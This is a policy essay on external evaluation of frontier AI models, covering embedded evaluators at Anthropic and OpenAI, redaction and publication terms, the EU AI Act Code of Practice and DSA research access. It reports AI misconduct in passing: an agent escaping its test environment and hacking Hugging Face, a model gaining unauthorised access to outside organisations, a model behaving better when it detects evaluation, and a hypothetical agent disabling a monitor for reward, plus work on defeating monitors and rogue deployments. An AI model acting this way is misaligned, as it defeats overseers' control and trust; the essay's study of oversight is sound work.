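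Testing at the same time as the American agencies would have been better for the British institute than waiting its turn. If the agencies took the full 30 days in the executive order, and the institute then took the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum, testing would last about 58 days, longer than a developer is likely to hold back a finished model. If both governments tested at once, they could finish in 30 days. The United States could still secure its own systems first by asking the developer to delay the public release. Sharing a model with a second government adds a place from which it could leak or, as in July, act outside a test, but the official quoted by Politico did not give that as the reason.

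Both Anthropic and the Center for American Progress want a statutory process for restricting unsafe models. The centre proposes that Congress consider giving the president temporary power to restrict them, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Congress could also require each order to name the dangerous uses it is meant to stop and to leave verified research open to people of any nationality. Under such a law, the government could have blocked security work on Fable in June without taking the model away from everyone else.

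## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Most external evaluators, like the British institute, used to work in the short period before a launch. The developer lent them a nearly finished model to test for days or weeks, and often had to approve what they published. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few evaluators work inside the company, where they could see training records, internal tests and staff discussions. These evaluators can see far more than other outside researchers, but they can't publish everything they see.

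### Publication by permission

OpenAI described the older arrangement in November 2025, when it published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. One excerpt allowed an evaluator to publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI approved it in writing. It defined confidential information to include unreleased models, their outputs and anything the evaluator produced with them. A model counted as unreleased if that version was not yet public on the proposed publication date.

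Suppose an evaluator tests a version in July, and OpenAI trains it further and launches the result in August. The July version never became public, so its answers are still confidential in September, even though millions of people are using its successor. The evaluator could repeat the tests on the public model, but probably without access to the raw reasoning or the reduced safeguards that made the July tests useful.

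Another, milder excerpt let researchers publish results from the public version of a model without approval and ended most confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets. But one excerpt made the contract's own terms confidential. An evaluator bound by that clause would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers what the contract had kept out of a report.

OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It approved detailed reports, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. Outsiders can't tell how many reports it refused, or how many evaluators softened theirs before submitting them.

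METR got freer terms a few months later, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR studied whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to stop. The companies could withhold non-public information about themselves but had no right to approve the report.

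METR was open about the pilot's compromises. A company could leave without the public finding out, even after seeing worrying results, as long as it had not yet approved any of its information for the report. METR contested relatively few redactions, and it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It said its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced these decisions.

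### What a finished model can't show

Short tests before release have continued. In September 2026, Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, and could see the model's chain of thought on only two of those days.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests miss important risks. Companies use their models internally long before release, and during that time a model with harmful goals could start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

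Apollo Research ran into this last problem when it tested Google's Argon model. Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors but mentioned being evaluated much more often, so Apollo Research was less confident that the model's behaviour had really improved. When a tester asked Argon whether it was being evaluated, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

An embedded evaluator could check the company's evidence from earlier stages. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the organisation names four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it:

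- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests did not bring it out;
- the model never attempted it while the company was using it internally;
- the developer would notice if the model's reasoning turned towards it.

A coding agent rewarded for finishing tasks might learn that it finishes more of them if it first disables a monitor. Later training might suppress the habit in most situations. A three-day test of the final version could easily miss it, but the training records would show the agent disabling the monitor and receiving the reward. To check the third claim, an evaluator would need records of how the company's staff had used the model.

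METR's tests of monitoring systems support Apollo Research's argument. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar result from OpenAI, after a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring system. An outsider with only an API account could not have tested either company's monitoring.

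### The autumn agreements

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did so on 12 September. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR such access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models.

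METR's team at Anthropic can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can require some redactions.

The details for OpenAI come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

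| Evaluator and host | Staff and duration | What the evaluator may see | Who decides on access | What the developer may keep out of reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, end date unclear | Internal tools and systems, almost as Anthropic's own risk team does | Unclear | Non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, some staff | OpenAI selects the material; the two sides dispute the scope | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
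| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within agreed limits | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI rules on each request for more | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
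| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers, number and duration unclear | Model internals | Unclear | Unclear |

Unlike the others, Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for them, though it plans to publish some. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence about them.

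The agreements with OpenAI are narrower than METR's with Anthropic. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that it has not met Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

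OpenAI could reasonably argue that a company should start small when it gives outsiders access to its systems. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

### Requests, appeals and unreleased models

Transluce has published its terms in unusual detail. It can ask for more access at any point, and will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It takes any disagreement first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach that committee directly. The committee oversees the company independently of its managers, but it is part of OpenAI's structure, so no outside arbitrator decides the appeal.

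Under the strictest term, Transluce will be able to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish any results about it. If Apollo Research is right that some of the worst risks appear during internal use, this rule hides evidence about the models for which the public most needs it. The Safety and Security Committee, which is above the managers, will still receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings.

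OpenAI has good reason to keep some of these results secret before a launch, since they could reveal its plans to competitors. That reason is much weaker after the launch, so OpenAI could let Transluce publish the results once the model, or a close successor, is public. Ordinary redactions could protect details that still need to stay secret, such as a working method for defeating OpenAI's monitoring.

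Apollo Research has a different restriction. It can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo Research would need a statement from OpenAI or records showing the gap before it could publish the claim. The rule prevents it from publishing a misunderstood remark as fact, but also lets OpenAI keep an awkward fact out of the report by refusing to confirm it when there is no other evidence. Apollo Research may report that refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

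### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows what embedded evaluators can learn and how much of it they may have to withhold. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

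METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

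Readers can examine those numbers, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its main conclusions about risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions freely. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

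Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how AI accelerates research could help competitors accelerate theirs. If the acceleration is dangerous, full publication could increase the danger. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking METR's judgment. The published range of 1.1 to 2.9 runs from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so readers who accept a figure of about two have to trust METR's reading of the hidden evidence.

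METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another team might therefore interpret it differently. Anthropic could let a second evaluator review the evidence under the same confidentiality rules and publish its own conclusion. Competitors would learn little more, and readers would find out whether the result depended on METR's judgment.

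METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more doubtful private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

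Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but left out how close that estimate was to the warning threshold and how unsure the company was about it. The omission mattered because Anthropic treats fast AI-driven progress as an early warning of danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. No outside researcher could have compared the public sentence with the company's estimate without seeing the private version. The review is the best public example so far of what embedded access can add, because it told readers something specific that the company's own report had not.

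### The dispute over Apollo Research's scope

Apollo Research planned to assess its four claims in two stages and publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on testing, internal use and the chance of detection. On 4 December, less than three weeks after OpenAI signed the agreement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public over what it covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at another organisation, Nightingale, thought this might prevent a definitive result.

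OpenAI called Meinke's description a mischaracterisation, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports.

OpenAI's original announcement is consistent with both accounts. OpenAI promised "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data, which let it choose how much to provide, and it listed this material only for the first stage. If OpenAI is limiting the first stage to part of one training process but plans to widen the second, Meinke's complaint about the full scope would be too strong. If the limit applies to the whole pilot, Apollo Research won't be able to assess whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, because the evidence for that is in records of employees' use of the models. Publishing the agreed scope, with only confidential names removed, would settle much of the argument.

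EconoTimes notes that Apollo Research had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. An evaluator might reasonably accept such terms to learn something and build trust for a later assessment, but the developer may then get credit for inviting an evaluator who can't answer the main question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

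### Three dismissals

Embedded evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company also said it had uncovered a pattern of misconduct.

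In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information. They warned that what OpenAI had said inside and outside the company about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Both statements appear in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

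These public statements aren't enough to tell which account is right. OpenAI has to be able to punish serious leaks, or it could not safely let employees discuss secrets with outsiders. But the dismissals, even if justified, could make employees more cautious. An engineer who isn't sure which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably say less than the rules permit. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on interviews, and an evaluator at OpenAI would lose a useful source if employees gave only guarded answers.

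OpenAI could reduce this problem with little effort by giving staff a written list of what they may discuss with each embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. It could also give employees a way to send evaluators questions or concerns without going through their manager. The company could still punish deliberate leaks.

### AEF-1 and the right to describe limits

Evaluators' reports are hard to compare because their contracts impose so many different restrictions. The AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes independent testing, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. Transluce will use it in its final report to document the conditions its staff worked under at OpenAI. Readers will then be able to see, for example, that a finding of "no evidence of deception" came from a six-week assessment of a handful of models,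 and which requests for further evidence OpenAI refused.

AEF-1 can help evaluators negotiate, since each one can ask for conditions that others in its field already expect. Because the standard is public, it also makes it harder for a developer to present a restricted test as a full independent audit. But it is voluntary, so it can't make a developer grant access or accept criticism.

For this to work, evaluators need the right to report on their own limits. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers OpenAI's agreement to it essential to the pilot. METR and Transluce have similar rights to disclose important redactions. Under the 2025 contract clause that made the contract's terms confidential, Apollo Research might have needed OpenAI's permission to complain about its scope in December. This time the public learned of the problem within weeks, early enough to fix it.

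The right has already made METR's reports easier to interpret. At the top of its report on February and March, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the text. In November, it warned that the majority of its most informative evidence was missing. Without these statements, readers could easily have given both reports the same weight.

An evaluator still has to decide which redactions are important enough to mention, and may not want to offend a company whose cooperation it needs next year. METR acknowledged that this decision was subjective in its early pilot. A standard could reduce the pressure by requiring the evaluator to state in every report how many passages the developer removed, the general type of information in each, and whether each removal affected a conclusion. Small redactions would then appear in the same list as serious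 ones, so mentioning a redaction would not look like an accusation.

### Deep access for a few

Six evaluators inside Anthropic can help only indirectly a political scientist who wants last year's model or a journalist with a suspended account. They can find faults that the developer then fixes, or catch a misleading claim that other researchers would have relied on. They may also show that a developer can share training records safely, which would weaken its reasons for refusing everyone else.

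However, these evaluators mostly study whether models deceive their developers, escape monitoring or speed up AI research. Those subjects require inside access more than most, so they are a sensible place to start. Researchers who study racial bias, copyright or bad medical advice gain little from the results. Readers also can't repeat an embedded assessment, because they don't have the same access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

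Transluce agrees that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight and says it will support wider access for other researchers. An evaluator inside a company could help widen access by publishing its test code and running tests for people outside the company. For example, a university group could send Transluce a set of questions about political bias, and Transluce could run them on an unreleased model and return the overall scores. OpenAI would have to allow this, and it currently does not, because it prohibits publishing results about internal-only models.

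Developers have a good argument for keeping the number of embedded evaluators small, because every additional organisation with access to training secrets is another target for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information, but the incidents show that attackers target evaluators too.

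### Tests that neither side has to reveal

Some of this conflict could have a technical solution. *Position* (2025), a paper on the external evaluation of closed models, argues that evaluators and developers need "mutual privacy". The developer wants to protect the model's weights and other secrets. The evaluator wants to hide the test questions, because a developer that knows them could train the model to answer them well without making it better or safer. Ordinary API testing protects the weights but sends every question to the developer. Embedding evaluators may expose even more of their methods, since METR and Transluce work on equipment the developer supplies.

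The paper considers cryptography and special hardware. Cryptography can let two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. For example, if the evaluator's secret input is 3 and the developer's secret weight is 5, the evaluator encrypts the 3 and sends it to the developer. With a suitable kind of encryption, the developer can multiply the encrypted number by 5 without decrypting it. The evaluator then decrypts the answer and gets 15, and the developer never learns that the input was 3.

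In this example, the evaluator can divide 15 by 3 to find the weight. A language model combines billions of weights before it produces an answer, which makes them much harder to work out. But the attack by Carlini and colleagues shows that outputs can still reveal some of them, so the developer would need to limit what the evaluator gets back. The larger problem is that encrypted calculation is so much slower than ordinary calculation that running a large model this way is impractical for most tests.

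Hardware offers a faster method. Some processors have a protected area, called a secure enclave, that keeps data encrypted in memory and hides it even from the owner of the machine. A test could work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the test and releases only certain results, such as an average score. Both inspect its code.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the program and signs it, so that both sides can confirm that the agreed program is running.
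3. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. The processor decrypts both inside the protected area.
4. The program runs the test, releases the agreed results and deletes everything else.

The developer could also publish a hash of the weights, and the enclave could confirm that the weights it tested match the hash. This would stop a developer from substituting a better-behaved model for the test. It would not prove that customers were using that model, so someone would need to run the same check on the servers that handle customers' requests.

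Both sides would have to trust the company that made the processor, and researchers have broken the protection of secure enclaves before. A developer might therefore hesitate to put its most valuable weights in an enclave on a machine it did not control. It could keep the machine in its own data centre, but its physical access would make it easier to carry out some attacks that expose the evaluator's questions.

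These methods suit tests that the evaluator can write in advance. They could measure bias across a million questions, or apply a lie detector to a model's activations and return only its accuracy. They can't replace an interview with an engineer, or an investigation in which one strange document leads an evaluator to ask for another. METR could not have found the difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report by running a program on the model.

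A sealed test may be more useful than an embedded evaluator for the many researchers who will never work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. A university group could study an unreleased model or its activations without seeing the weights, and could repeat the test on the next version. The developer would still have to agree to run the test, review the program and pay for the computing, but it would not have to share its training secrets or trust the group with its data.

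## European rules that require access

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI depend on agreements that the developer can decline to renew. The European Union has gone further by making some outside testing part of how developers show that they obey the law. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. An older EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms. That right could help researchers study what people do with chatbots, which model tests don't cover.

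### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce serious risks. It doesn't require anyone outside the company to take part, and an explanatory passage mentions external testing only as one option.

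The firmer requirement comes from a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote to turn the Act's general duties into specific steps. Its chapter on safety and security is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A company that signs the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act, although following the Code isn't conclusive proof. Signing also gives the company less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

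The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta isn't on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Companies that haven't signed have the same duties under Article 55 but must show in some other adequate way that they meet them. Such a company could argue that its own staff had tested a model well enough. The Commission could disagree, but it would have to rely on the general wording of the Act, because the company never promised to bring in outsiders.

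### Testing before release

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the European market. Independent external evaluators have to test the model as part of that assessment, with two exceptions.

One exception covers models that are no more dangerous than a model the developer can already treat as safe. For example, a developer that has fully assessed its strongest model can skip outside testing of a smaller one if the smaller model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen, scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and has no other difference that the developer knows would materially raise the risk. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could be exempt from outside tests on biological weapons but not from tests on cyberattacks.

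The other exception applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The developer must start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty of lacking outside evaluators when it decides whether the model is safe enough to release. This exception is easier to abuse because few organisations can do the work, and a developer could put them off by offering too little time or demanding too much secrecy. But the developer has to justify using either exception in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so officials could check what terms it had offered.

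The Code leaves several important words open:

| Requirement | What the Code specifies | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate access | Activations, token scores, chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures, "as appropriate" | Which of these a particular test needs |
| Adequate time | At least 20 business days, as an example that suits most tests | When a shorter test is enough |
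| Adequate qualifications | Expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, information security, and agreement to protect trade secrets | How much expertise, and who judges it |
| Independence | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | How much paid work amounts to dependence |

Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, far short of the 20 business days in the Code, but the Code gives that period only as an example. OpenAI could argue that Apollo's test was a short addition to longer ones, or that three days were enough for that method. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI broke its commitment. The company has to describe the access it gave evaluators, or have them describe it, but the full account goes to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary.

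Charnock and colleagues tried to make the standard more concrete by matching their three access levels to the Code's definition of "appropriate", which covers best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. They treated their lowest level as best practice, and therefore as the minimum. They counted the second level, which includes log-probabilities and further training, as the state of the art because some developers had already offered these. They placed the third level, which includes access to activations, beyond the state of the art.

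This reading is sensible, but a developer could dispute it. The Code provides for evaluators to have "adequate" access but never defines the word, and it uses "appropriate" only to qualify the list of what that access may include.

A bigger difficulty is that the standard depends on what developers already do. The Code defines best practice as the method developers accept among themselves as the best. If they all gave evaluators one week of queries, one week could start to look like best practice. The standard can also rise. Since Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, OpenAI has agreed to let Goodfire study a model's internals and to show Apollo Research selected training checkpoints. Access that was experimental in January may soon count as the state of the art, which signatories have accepted they will often need to meet or exceed.

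### Free access after release

The Code's most useful requirement for researchers applies once a model is on the market. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. Models that qualify as similarly safe are also exempt from this requirement. The developer may provide access through an API, on its premises, on its own hardware or by publishing the weights.

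Evaluators would see reasoning that ordinary customers don't, and the developer would have to offer more than its existing research credits. It must also publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, so researchers can start checking whether a company is keeping its promise by looking for those criteria and applying.

Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. This covers both lawsuits and blocked accounts, whereas the voluntary promises that developers have made so far mostly concern lawsuits. Evaluators keep the protection as long as they:

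- don't deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- don't deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and delete any they come across as soon as the law allows;
- don't deliberately use their access for activities that seriously endanger public safety;
- don't use their findings to threaten the developer, its users or others;
- follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

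That procedure can't let the developer delay publication more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. This restricts researchers much less than the confidentiality agreement for Anthropic's jailbreak bounty does.

The promise has two limits. On its most natural reading, it covers only evaluators the developer selected, so a journalist who tests ChatGPT through an ordinary account gets nothing from it. It also covers only systemic risks. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for others, and the Code's examples include discrimination and threats to privacy. But the developer makes the first judgment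 about whether such a problem is a systemic risk of its model. If it decides that racist answers are not, a researcher who studies them has no claim to free access under the Code.

These rules wouldn't override the ban on Transluce's publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models either, because they apply to models on the market.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The duties of general-purpose model developers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the start date for enforcement against general-purpose model developers did not change.

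Models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The extra time will matter little for OpenAI's older models, because the company will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

The European Commission can now demand documents, require access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Some outside researchers could then get access without the developer choosing them, though they would be working on the Commission's questions.

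The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The Office asked companies how they secured their models, monitored them after release and allowed independent external testing, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

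During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

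Lawyers disagree about whether these powers reach a model that the developer is still testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act, like a product safety law, is built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. If the Commission is right, it could ask about the internal-only models that Transluce is not allowed to publish about. The AI Office would have to keep any trade secrets confidential, but it would at least have seen the evidence.

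The Office may struggle to use its powers fully. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the first requests went to dozens of companies. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks to answer one question about one developer. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office had the legal powers but needed more money, expertise and political support.

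Researchers can help by reporting suspected breaches through the Office's complaint tool, which is open to anyone. A qualified evaluator whom every developer turns away could submit the rejections as evidence. The Office could also publish a summary of how each company interprets "adequate" access, with trade secrets removed. Evaluators could then compare the offers, and a developer with an unusually narrow interpretation would have to defend it in public.

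### A right to data from large platforms

Under the AI Act, developers still choose most of the evaluators who get access. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives that decision to a regulator. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated as very large. Researchers can ask for data that the platform doesn't publish, such as internal figures on how it recommends or removes content. The procedure works as follows:

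1. The researcher applies through an EU portal. The application must show that she belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the result, discloses her funding and can keep the data safe. It must also explain why she needs the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or to children's health, or a platform's attempts to reduce one. She must promise to publish the results free of charge.
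2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base assesses the application. For Meta, Google, TikTok and X, that country is Ireland. The researcher can also apply through the regulator in her own country, which gives an initial opinion.
3. The deciding regulator has 80 working days. If it approves, it gives her the status of a vetted researcher and sends the platform a formal request that sets a deadline and the conditions of access.
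4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only because it doesn't have the data, or because access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the request.
5. The regulator decides on the platform's objection within another 15 days.
6. The researcher gets the data, sometimes only inside a secure computing environment, and can lose access if she breaks the conditions.

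This is a large improvement on the AI developers' access programmes. A platform can't reject a study because it dislikes the topic, and it has to give reasons for any objection. But the procedure is slow. It opened on 29 October 2025, and someone who applied that day could not count on a decision before late February 2026.

The best-known disputes concern a simpler right in the same article, which lets researchers collect data that is already public. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this too burdensome. That December, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, nearly two years after opening its investigation. X's terms had forbidden eligible researchers to collect public data automatically, and OpenAI has a similar rule for ChatGPT. A legal right can therefore take years to change a reluctant company's behavior, possibly longer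 than a typical research grant lasts.

### Whether Article 40 covers chatbots

The right to access public data is of little use for studying chatbots, because most conversations with them are private. To access those conversations, researchers would have to go through the full vetting procedure, and the chatbot would have to be part of a designated service.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, more than twice the threshold for designation. But Article 40 applies only after the Commission designates a service, and at the end of 2025 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT. It would also have to decide which parts of ChatGPT to cover. If it designated only the search feature, as a search engine, a researcher might get data on people who look up election news but not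 on people who ask the same chatbot for emotional support.

The case for access is stronger for AI features inside services the Commission has designated, such as Grok on X, Meta AI on Facebook and Instagram, and the AI summaries in Google Search. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. A researcher could argue that if X must assess those risks, data about how people use Grok on X concerns a risk on the platform. This argument wouldn't work for Grok's separate app or for Claude.

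Even if their application succeeded, researchers would get data about a service but no deeper access to its model. Article 40 would therefore complement the Code of Practice, under which evaluators can test a model but learn little about its users.

### What people do with chatbots

Red teaming can show that a chatbot will give someone the wrong polling station, but not how many voters ask it where to vote. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit that campaigns for civil rights online, calls this the "use case information gap" in *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024). Researchers knew of many possible harms from AI but had no good way to find out which were common.

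The gap makes some policies impossible to judge. After researchers found that chatbots gave inaccurate information about American elections, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about any country's elections. This blocked correct answers as well as wrong ones. Nobody outside Google could tell whether the policy did more good than harm, because they didn't know how many people had relied on Gemini for election information. Intuition can also mislead. Parents and teachers feared that ChatGPT would cause a surge in cheating, but early research found that high school students were cheating no more than before.

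Nicholas proposes three ways to share usage data:

| Method | How it works | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data donation | Users give researchers their own chat histories, through a company's tool or a browser extension | Users consent | Donors may differ from other users |
| Transparency reports | The company publishes statistics on use in areas such as health and education | Little risk to privacy | The company controls the method and may choose flattering figures |
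| Direct access | Researchers study chat logs, or the company runs searches for them | Researchers can ask their own questions | Serious risks to privacy and trade secrets |

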